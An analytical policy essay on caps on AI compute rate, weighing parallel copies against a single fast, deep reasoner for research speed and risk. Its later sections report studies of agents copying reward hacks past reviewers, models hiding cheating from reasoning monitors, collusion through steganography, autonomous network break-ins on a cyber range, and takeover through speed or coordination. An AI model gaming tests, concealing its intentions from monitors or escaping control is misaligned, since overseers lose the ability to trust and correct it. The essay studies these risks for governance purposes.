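If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the effective effort. Making the original researchers a hundred times faster produces a hundred times the effort, if their experiments speed up too, because it is like giving them a hundred years instead of one. To match that with copies alone, a developer would need 10,000 times as many researchers, which would use a hundred times as much of a rate cap as the speedup would.

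Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, consider three imaginary companies with the same total computing power for experiments:

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time to work | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | None above the median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Normal range |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

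AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if NormalCorp would make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times as fast.

They allow for a harsh parallelization penalty, with λ at 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and at 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase roughly triples effective effort. AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in workers therefore multiplies effective effort by only about three, while its 50-fold increase in speed multiplies it by the full 50. Together they increase effective effort about 160-fold, before any gain from better staff. The guess of 20 is much lower, probably because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

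The argument is weaker because a week is an unnaturally short time for a research project. SlowCorp might spend much of the week getting started, and its slowdown would then be larger than the speed-up we should expect from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this, but note that 50 years may also be more than 50 times as useful as one year.

Others expect much larger speed-ups. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how quickly AI could go from automating the best engineers' coding to far exceeding human ability in general. Its multipliers for the speed of research, as listed in the April 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, rise from 5 for a superhuman coder to 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for a general superintelligence. The essay argues against such large multipliers. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up 2,000-fold only if the steps that stay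 at the old pace took no more than 0.05% of the original time.

A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* says that the essay gives too little weight to the computing power available for experiments, and offers pure mathematics as an example of research that needs none. With a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, the commenter expects progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. Speed alone would account for a factor of 1,000, so the example gives little indication of how much the extra copies would contribute.

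### Is there a limit to useful copies?

Under Jones's formula, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in a day, however small λ is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. If every engineer alive joined a robot factory today, the factory's productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

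Trammell instead sets effective research effort equal to the number of researchers available or the number that current methods can use productively, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise the second number, and one of Trammell's examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents.

This matters for forecasts in which AI improves its own software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this loop with a parameter r, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. A harsher parallelization penalty or a faster rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas lowers r. Trammell adds that past growth rates may not reveal whether progress will accelerate, because human researchers have probably never been numerous enough to reach the limit. If coordination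 methods improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI copies have an advantage over people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to jump when AI takes over research. But copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have already solved this problem.

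Experiments set a separate limit, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with two days of thinking followed by a one-day training run, and each round depends on the last. The project takes 60 days, and even instant thinking would only cut that to 20. A hundred copies could test many ideas in each round and perhaps finish in fewer rounds, but they would need more chips for the experiments.

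Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Nobody has measured λ for the hundreds of thousands or millions of copies that a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows. The experiments described above used at most 32 agents, except Moonshot's swarm, which used up to 100.

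The value of λ determines how much a cap would slow research. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that an AI researcher at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on installed capacity, or about 100,000 H100s, would then allow 10,000 of these researchers instead of AutomatedCorp's 200,000. With λ at 0.3, removing 95% of the copies would reduce effective effort by only about 60%. If current methods couldn't use more than 10,000 researchers, the cap wouldn't reduce effective effort at all.

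## How would a developer divide a fixed compute rate?

The best way to use a fixed number of FLOP/s depends on the job. To compare jobs, the calculations below assume that a developer uses the whole cap for one job. They count operations performed, at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Except where stated, they leave out attention, speculative decoding and the text the model reads.

They also need a top speed for a single copy. Assume that a model with 100 billion active parameters can reach 750 tokens per second, the speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol. The square root rule gives about 2,400 tokens per second for a model a tenth the size and 240 for one ten times the size.

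Two results on Cerebras chips suggest these speeds are roughly right. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports about 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B, which uses about 5 billion parameters per token. The rule predicts 3,300. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. The rule predicts 1,300.

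### Four caps and three model sizes

The table gives the total tokens per second that each cap allows, summed over all copies.

| Cap (FLOP/s) | 10 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5,000 | **500** | **50** |
| 10^16 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 10^18 | 50 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 10^20 | 5 billion | 500 million | 50 million |

Bold type marks the two cases where the cap slows even a single copy. At top speed, one copy of the smallest model uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one of the middle model 1.5 × 10^14 and one of the largest 5 × 10^14. A cap above a model's figure limits only how many copies of it can run at top speed.

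### One chain of a million tokens

If each token depends on those before it, only one copy can work on the chain. A copy with 100 billion active parameters, running at 750 tokens per second, finishes the chain in 22 minutes under any cap above 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^14 FLOP/s slows the copy to 500 tokens per second, so the chain takes 33 minutes.

(A developer would have to join several responses to get a chain this long. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model writes at most 128,000 tokens per response, so a million would take eight responses and nearly fill its context window of 1.05 million.)

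| Time for the chain | 10^14 | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters | 33 minutes | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Model ten times larger | 5.6 hours | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Attention included | 5.2 hours | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Cap on installed capacity | Not possible | 2.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |

The larger model takes 70 minutes because of its lower top speed, and raising the cap doesn't help.

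The attention row assumes a design like Llama 3's, scaled up to 100 billion parameters. At about 60,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights, and the whole chain takes 9.3 times as much arithmetic as the weights alone. By the end, the copy performs about 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well below a cap of 10^16. If attention took as little arithmetic as it does in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the chain would take about 37 minutes under the lowest cap instead of 5.2 hours. Both times assume that the chips can read the growing cache without slowing down.

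A cap on installed capacity affects the chain much sooner. A limit of 10^14 FLOP/s is a tenth of one H100's capacity, so the developer couldn't use even one. A limit of 10^16 FLOP/s allows ten H100s, and Erdil's simple formula gives 132 tokens per second for a dense 100-billion-parameter model running on them.

The same limit rules out the faster Cerebras hardware. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that one wafer performs 1.56 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and has 44 gigabytes of fast memory. The model's 16-bit weights fill 200 gigabytes, so they need five wafers, which have a combined capacity of 7.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A cap on installed capacity therefore starts to slow this copy at a level about 500 times higher than a cap on operations does.

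Larger models need more wafers. In an example from Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 needs 24, which together provide 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Cerebras advertises eight times as many FLOP/s per wafer because it assumes the chip can skip most multiplications by zero. If a regulator used the advertised figure, the same 24 wafers would come to about three times a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s.

### A million separate attempts

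Suppose the developer wants a million attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and has a program that recognizes a correct answer. The attempts take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the chain. The table assumes that each copy writes 50 tokens per second, and it leaves out the computation for checking answers. For the capacity cap, it assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic a quarter of the time.

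| Time for the search | 10^14 | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters | 231 days | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Model ten times larger | 6.3 years | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| Attention included | 251 days | 2.5 days | 36 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Cap on installed capacity | Not possible | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 3.3 minutes |

Up to 10^18, a cap a hundred times higher makes the search a hundred times faster. At 10^20, the arithmetic for the 100-billion-parameter model would take only 20 seconds, but an attempt takes 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second. All million copies can run at once, and together they use a tenth of the cap. (That rate, 10^19, is also the highest compute threshold below which Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would let a developer escape strict liability for harm.)

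To finish sooner, the developer needs faster copies. At 750 tokens per second, an attempt takes 13 seconds, but a million copies at that speed would perform 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which exceeds the cap. Under the cap, a million copies could run at no more than 500 tokens per second, so the search would take 20 seconds.

At 10^16 and 10^18, a search with the larger model takes ten times as long, so the larger model is worth using only if its success rate makes up for the extra time. At 10^20 and 50 tokens per second, the search takes no longer than with the smaller model, so the developer might as well use the larger one.

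### Jobs that are partly sequential

Most large jobs combine a sequential part with work that many copies can share. Let s be the sequential share of the tokens and F the FLOP/s that one copy performs at top speed. If the copies can use the whole cap for the shared work, the two parts take equal time when

**cap = F × (1 − s)/s**

Raising the cap beyond this level can at most halve the total time, because the sequential part still takes just as long. For the 100-billion-parameter model, F is 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The level is 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s if 10% of the job is sequential and 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s if 0.1% is. The level reaches 10^20 FLOP/s only when fewer than two tokens in a million are sequential. Real teams also use tokens to coordinate, which raises the level somewhat.

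The developer can run copies at different speeds. Under a cap of 10^18 operations per second, 66 copies running at 750 tokens per second use 1% of the budget, and the other 99% is enough for 99,000 copies at 50 tokens per second. The fast copies could do the planning and other steps that hold up the rest of the work, while the slow ones search or test.

### When nobody can check the answers

Without a reliable way to check answers, Brown and colleagues gained little from making more than about 100 attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, 100 attempts take 33 minutes under a 10^14 cap and 20 seconds under a 10^16 cap. A developer with a higher cap would do better to use the extra compute for a larger model or longer reasoning than for more attempts.

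### When the answer is urgent

Parallel attempts can be worthwhile under a deadline even when they use more computation than one long attempt. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems. A vote among separate attempts needed about nine times as many tokens as one longer chain of reasoning to reach a given accuracy, but reached it 1.6 times faster. The chips could run 16 attempts in almost the same time as one because each reading of the model's weights from memory served all 16.

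Under a capacity cap, the extra attempts therefore use almost no additional capacity. Under a cap on operations, the vote needs about 14 times the FLOP/s, because it does nine times the work in less time. The result also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't trained to reason at length, separate attempts used fewer tokens as well.

Commercial prices also depend on urgency. OpenAI charges $25 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, half the standard price, if the customer can wait for batch processing. Ultrafast costs twelve times as much. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day.

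A low cap still allows a lot of work if the developer is not in a hurry. At 10^16 FLOP/s, they could complete 13 of the million-attempt searches in a month.

### A forecast of the division

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates how a leading developer would divide its compute between copies and speed when it runs AI researchers. It estimates that hardware equal to 100,000 H100s, or about 10^20 FLOP/s, could run a model with 10 trillion parameters at one extreme as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or at the other as 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. Running each copy 30 times faster would cut total tokens per second by a factor of 15.

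The forecast derives these numbers from memory size and bandwidth, without checking how much computation they require. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the 440,000 copies would perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, four times the cap, while the 1,000 fast copies would use about a quarter of the cap.

With more hardware, AI 2027 expects the developer to choose a division between the extremes, and to change it during 2027:

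| | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP/s performed | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

The last row again applies the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter. Total output nearly quadruples while the arithmetic required falls by a quarter, because the model shrinks to a fifth of its size with no loss of ability. AI 2027 assumes very fast algorithmic progress makes this possible. It calls the roughly even split between copies and speed a naive guess, and predicts that developers will favor speed from 2028, when additional copies would bring smaller gains.

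### What a tightening cap takes away first

Throughput falls as soon as the cap binds. If a cap of 10^20 applied to the fleet that AI 2027 forecasts for the end of 2027, the developer could keep the same model running at the same speed, but with only 58,000 copies instead of 600,000. The fleet would then finish about a tenth as many tasks.

A chip shortage has already forced developers to ration throughput. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Epoch expects a continued shortage to push everyday users toward smaller models, while the largest models go to the most valuable work, such as programming.

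A tighter cap also makes it worth using smaller models and fewer attempts on each problem. Roberts and colleagues add a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla law:

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ**

Here k is the number of attempts, and the loss measures how unlikely it is that at least one succeeds. With C FLOP of inference for each token position, the developer can make k = C/(2N) attempts. A larger model shrinks the second term but allows fewer attempts, which enlarges the last term. For a fixed amount of training data, setting the derivative to zero gives a best model size proportional to C^(γ/(α + γ)) and a best number of attempts proportional to C^(α/(α + γ)). If α and γ were equal, a developer with a hundredth of the compute per problem should use a model a tenth the size and make a tenth as many attempts.

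As a cap on operations per second tightens, a developer can reduce the number of copies and keep each one at full speed until only one is left. Suppose a developer starts with a million copies of the trillion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second, which uses all of a cap of 10^20 operations per second. A cap of 10^18 leaves room for 10,000 copies at that speed, and 10^16 for 100. At 10^14 there is only one, still at 50 tokens per second. The developer could instead run one copy of the 100-billion-parameter model at 500 tokens per second.

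Developers may give up speed earlier than this for commercial reasons. Xie and colleagues found that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 slowed from more than 100 tokens per second to about 70 in spring 2026, while standard service stayed at around 40. They don't give a cause, but an operator short of chips can serve more customers by putting more streams in each batch. A capacity cap would create the same incentive, but a cap on operations wouldn't. Under a cap on operations, a lone copy of the 100-billion-parameter model can generate 50 tokens per second until the limit falls below 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1% of what one H100 can perform.

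## Is one deep reasoner or a large group of copies the greater risk?

A tightening cap reduces the number of copies long before it slows the last remaining one, so it protects people well if the danger comes from large groups of agents. It protects them much less if a single agent that thinks fast and for a long time is dangerous on its own.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

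A developer can use its compute budget to gain speed by running single streams faster, to build a larger collective by running more copies, or to improve quality by using larger or better-trained models. Long reasoning is harder to classify. It works like extra speed if it produces an answer that a person would have reached after a few months, but it is closer to quality if it solves problems that no person could solve in a lifetime.

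Aguirre expects superintelligent systems to have all three advantages. They could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of information in mind at once, and form larger and more effective groups than humans do.

Bostrom thought quality was in one sense the most powerful form of superintelligence, because it might solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could solve directly. For example, he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Proust's. The theory of serial problems supports this view in part, since no feasible number of short attempts can replace a long enough chain of dependent steps. But the clearest examples of serial problems, such as repeated squaring, are harmless, and nobody has shown that designing a weapon or planning a coup has the same structure.

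Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A tight rate cap would interfere with the step from a lone deep reasoner to a large group, because the reasoner could design an excellent team of agents but couldn't run a large one.

### What one run did for $168

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports AI models' attempts to break into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

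*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of these runs. The table adds an earlier result from *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (ProPakistani, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 built a tool to decode a compiled program.

| Run | Time | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, decoding a program | 10 minutes | $1.73 | $10 |
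| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy, median | 42.6 hours | $429 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, median | 15.4 hours | $168 | $11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, fastest | 5.3 hours | $50 | $9 |

All four runs cost about $10 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra cost less in total than its predecessor because it finished sooner, and both did something GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. Because the hourly costs were so similar, a limit on the rate of computation wouldn't have separated the dangerous runs from harmless ones.

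The price also gives a rough upper limit on the compute. If OpenAI doesn't sell below cost and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the price of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would cover at most 5.5 H100s, which can perform no more than 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is about 1/18,000 of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap, and the limit applies whether the model worked in a single stream or divided the job among subagents. 5.5 H100s is also fewer than the 16 that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

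An attacker may soon be able to run a similar model privately. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The downloadable models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model.

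The result also doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning, because the models differed in more than how long they reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol might still succeed once in a thousand attempts, in which case about 4,600 attempts would give it a 99% chance of at least one success. An attacker can keep trying in a simulation, but on a real network each failed attempt risks alerting the defenders, which favors an agent that succeeds the first time.

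### Acting before people can respond

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that people couldn't keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. Meaningful control would require them to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre develops the earlier comparison with a chief executive, who now experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company experiences 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A one-hour meeting takes up more than a working week of company time. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the comparison persuasive. In Clark's account, the staff bypass the boss through well-meaning procedures, not rebellion, because the company can't work at its own speed if it has to wait for approval.

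The analogy combines two difficulties, the amount of work to supervise and the speed of each worker. Suppose the company instead had fifty times as many employees, all working at the executive's speed. The executive would face the same number of decisions per hour, but would have fifty times as long to react to each one. A rate cap limits the total work that people have to supervise, but it doesn't give them more time to stop a fast agent.

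AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to stopping a car. Even with perfect brakes, a car keeps moving until the driver reacts. For an AI agent, the equivalent distance is

**tokens written before a person responds = tokens per second × response time**

If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and act, a single agent can write 15,000 tokens in that time at 50 tokens per second, or 225,000 at 750 tokens per second. Lowering a cap from 10^20 to 10^16 FLOP/s changes neither number, but for a model with 100 billion active parameters, it reduces what a whole group of copies can write in those five minutes from 150 billion tokens to 15 million.

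Current agents often leave people more time than this. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in took 15.4 hours, so an alert security team might have stopped it.

The argument from speed also rests more on analogies than on measurements of people supervising fast agents. A related AI Impacts page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, offers the objection that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and this generally hasn't taken power away from them. The objection is weaker for agents that choose their own next steps, because a chess program or a calculator acts only when somebody uses it and within narrow limits.

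### Attacks, persuasion and work in large numbers

One successful break-in can do serious damage, but an operator with a large budget can carry out thousands at once. A run like the median one on Zero Energy uses at most 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^20 operations per second leaves room for at least 18,000 of them. Together they would complete about 29,000 break-ins a day if real networks were as easy to enter. Under a cap of 10^16, the operator would have guaranteed room for only one run at a time.

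Persuasion also depends on the number of conversations a model can hold. People read about five tokens per second, so a faster or deeper reasoner can't get more words to each reader. Under a 10^20 cap, a model with 100 billion active parameters could hold 100 million conversations at reading speed, leaving aside the compute it needs to read the replies. A cap of 10^16 would allow 10,000. The quality of the arguments still matters, and long reasoning might improve it, but a developer could prepare the best arguments once and have many copies deliver them with little further reasoning.

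*Keep the Future Human* warns of a labor market in which most workers can't provide much economic value beyond what AI can. At Aguirre's figure of 7 tokens per second for human thought, the same model under a 10^20 cap could write as many tokens as 71 million people thinking around the clock, or about 300 million people working 40 hours a week. This comparison covers the amount of thinking, not its quality, and leaves out the text the copies have to read. A single brilliant agent could replace some experts, but it couldn't answer every customer or keep every company's accounts.

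A cap on each system wouldn't necessarily limit displacement or mass persuasion, because copies that work separately don't count as one system under Aguirre's causal definition. To limit these harms, a regulator would have to add up all the copies a company runs.

More copies also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each copy independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster during a year. With ten million copies, at least one disaster is practically certain, according to the pass@k formula with disasters counted instead of successes. Cutting the number of copies to 100,000 still leaves a chance above 99.99%, while cutting it to 1,000 lowers the chance to about 10%. Tightening the cap may therefore do almost nothing about this kind of risk until the cap is very strict.

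### Flaws that copies share

Copies of a model tend to fail together because they have the same weights. Suppose 1,000 differently designed agents each have a 1% chance of misreading an unusual instruction. About ten will probably misread it. If the agents are copies of one model, there may instead be a 1% chance that nearly all of them misread it. The average number of failures is about the same, but a hospital system that can cope with ten failures might collapse under a thousand.

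Copies have an advantage here as well, because a flaw that testers find in one copy is in all of them. But testers will find the flaw only if the test resembles the situation in which it appears.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes such correlated failures in a survey of what can go wrong when many agents interact. It divides the failures into three types: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. An error that would be acceptable in one agent can also grow as others build on it. Security risks include attacks by swarms of agents and large-scale social engineering, in which agents trick people into giving them access or information.

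Agents that serve different owners are more likely to come into conflict than copies working for one developer. Collusion matters more among the copies, especially if some are assigned to check others. Hammond and colleagues add that a group may develop dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has alone, so testing one copy doesn't show whether the group is safe.

*Option control* applies this to an AI takeover. Even if no single agent could seize power, many agents might be able to do so together. Their ability to coordinate would then give them an option to take over. A smaller group might lack that option, so a cap could help, although a sufficiently capable agent could take over alone.

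### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how bad behavior spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit an honest program that failed, or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

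Most agents also saw what their teammates had submitted. The table gives the share that cheated in several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
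| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop them from spreading. A third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Warnings worked well only if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid told one agent in each network to always cheat and 64 to always behave honestly. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

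Copying can't explain all of the early cheating. In a network with 191 freely acting agents, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors. Vaid found that agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail the test. On a second programming problem, no agents in the networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The number of agents had little effect by itself. With an empty record, nobody cheated in teams of seven, and only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256. Whether agents cheated depended on what they could see. Cutting a team from 256 copies to 25 would limit how many agents one cheat could reach, but wouldn't necessarily make each agent less likely to copy it.

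One experiment suggests a risk for long-running single agents too. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An agent with a long context may therefore carry a bad habit from task to task, and handing the work to a new copy may mostly prevent this.

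These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so better training might reduce this risk without a limit on the number of agents. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

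### Which is easier to notice?

A large group needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and it spends some of its effort on coordination. Its members usually exchange messages that investigators can read. Ord points out that detecting a group by its size is difficult because operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than training. Agents could then cooperate without filling one large data center. Hammond and colleagues also list steganography, or hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, as a way for agents to collude.

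A single agent needs few chips, but long reasoning leaves a written record. A chain of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which the fast copy in the earlier example writes in 22 minutes. A person reading 250 words per minute would need 50 hours to read it, but another AI model could check it much more quickly than a person.

A model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of why it acted as it did. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the developers made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions. Written reasoning can also leave out the real causes of an answer even if nobody trained the model to hide them.

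### Fewer copies of the first human-level systems

If a developer reaches human-level ability mainly through long reasoning, the first such system will exist in fewer copies. This is one of the main arguments of the report that Ord wrote for GovAI, a research institute on AI policy. (Ord had made the same case in an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, so the two aren't independent support for it.)

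Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord argues that if the model needed 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given ability, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. The developer could run a hundredth as many copies at the same speed, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, which would be between a tenth of human speed and full human speed.

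Such systems might at first cost more than the people they could replace, so governments could watch demonstrations and researchers could study them before the systems affected many jobs. A rate cap would have a similar effect, since it would limit how many compute-intensive tasks a developer could complete.

Ord's argument is less reassuring about a single dangerous task. A developer could use 100,000 times the normal compute on just a few problems and get results that resemble those of a much more powerful model. Someone who stole a model to learn how to obtain chemical or biological weapons wouldn't need to run it widely either. But Ord cautions that current methods often reach a point where more compute stops helping.

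AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, shows how much longer thinking can improve performance in one narrow field. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 without searching through possible moves, which is about the level of a professional. With search, it reached 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would beat the version with it in about one game in 200,000.

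AlphaGo Zero also shows why the shortage of copies might not last. DeepMind let the network play with search, then trained it to choose the same moves without search, and repeated the process many times. If a similar method worked for language models, a developer could turn a deep reasoner into a model that needs less compute, and run many copies of it. Ord regards this as plausible but uncertain. It may work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

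### Which threats a lower cap reduces

The table compares two caps on the total operations that one developer performs. It assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters, except for the break-ins, which use the upper limit inferred from GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

| Threat | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s | Cap of 10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins like those on Zero Energy, running at once | at least 18,000 | at least 1 |
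| Conversations at reading speed | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Full-time workers matched in amount of thinking | 300 million | 30,000 |
| Tokens one fast copy writes in five minutes | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| Longest line of reasoning in a day | 65 million tokens | 65 million tokens |

The lower cap reduces the first three threats about ten-thousandfold because they depend on throughput. It doesn't reduce the last two, which depend on serial speed and reasoning length. Break-ins depend on both throughput and ability, since the number of copies matters only if the model can break in.

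Any member of a large group of copies can reason for a long time, so at a given level of model ability, a developer with ten million copies poses at least as much risk as a developer with one. But a regulator who lowers the cap removes only the additional risk from the other copies. Most of the danger remains if one copy can already design a pandemic virus or take control of critical systems. If no single copy can, the number of copies and their ability to work together matter much more.

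None of the experiments described here compares a deep reasoner with a large group on the same dangerous task with the same compute. The AI Security Institute could test this on Zero Energy by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the compute of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run, once as a single agent making one long attempt and once as a team. If the team broke in and the single agent didn't, a tight cap would offer more protection against such attacks than the results so far suggest.

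## What would limits on tokens per second, number of agents or context length do?

Lowering a cap on FLOP/s does little to restrain a single agent that thinks fast or for a long time. A regulator worried about such an agent could directly limit its speed, its memory or the length of its reasoning. Developers would adapt to each limit differently.

### Speed of a single stream

Suppose a law limits each stream to 50 tokens per second, which is close to the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with more chips, an agent at that limit would take 15 times as long to finish a chain of reasoning as an agent at 750 tokens per second, and it would write a fifteenth as much before a supervisor could react.

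A provider could measure speed by dividing the tokens in each response by the time the model took to write them. The law would have to require averaging over a short period. If the average covered a whole session, an agent that had waited ten minutes for a test could write 32,000 tokens in the next 43 seconds and still comply. Short periods are practical, since according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

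The limit would also have to exempt reading. At 50 tokens per second, a model would need 33 minutes to read a 100,000-token document.

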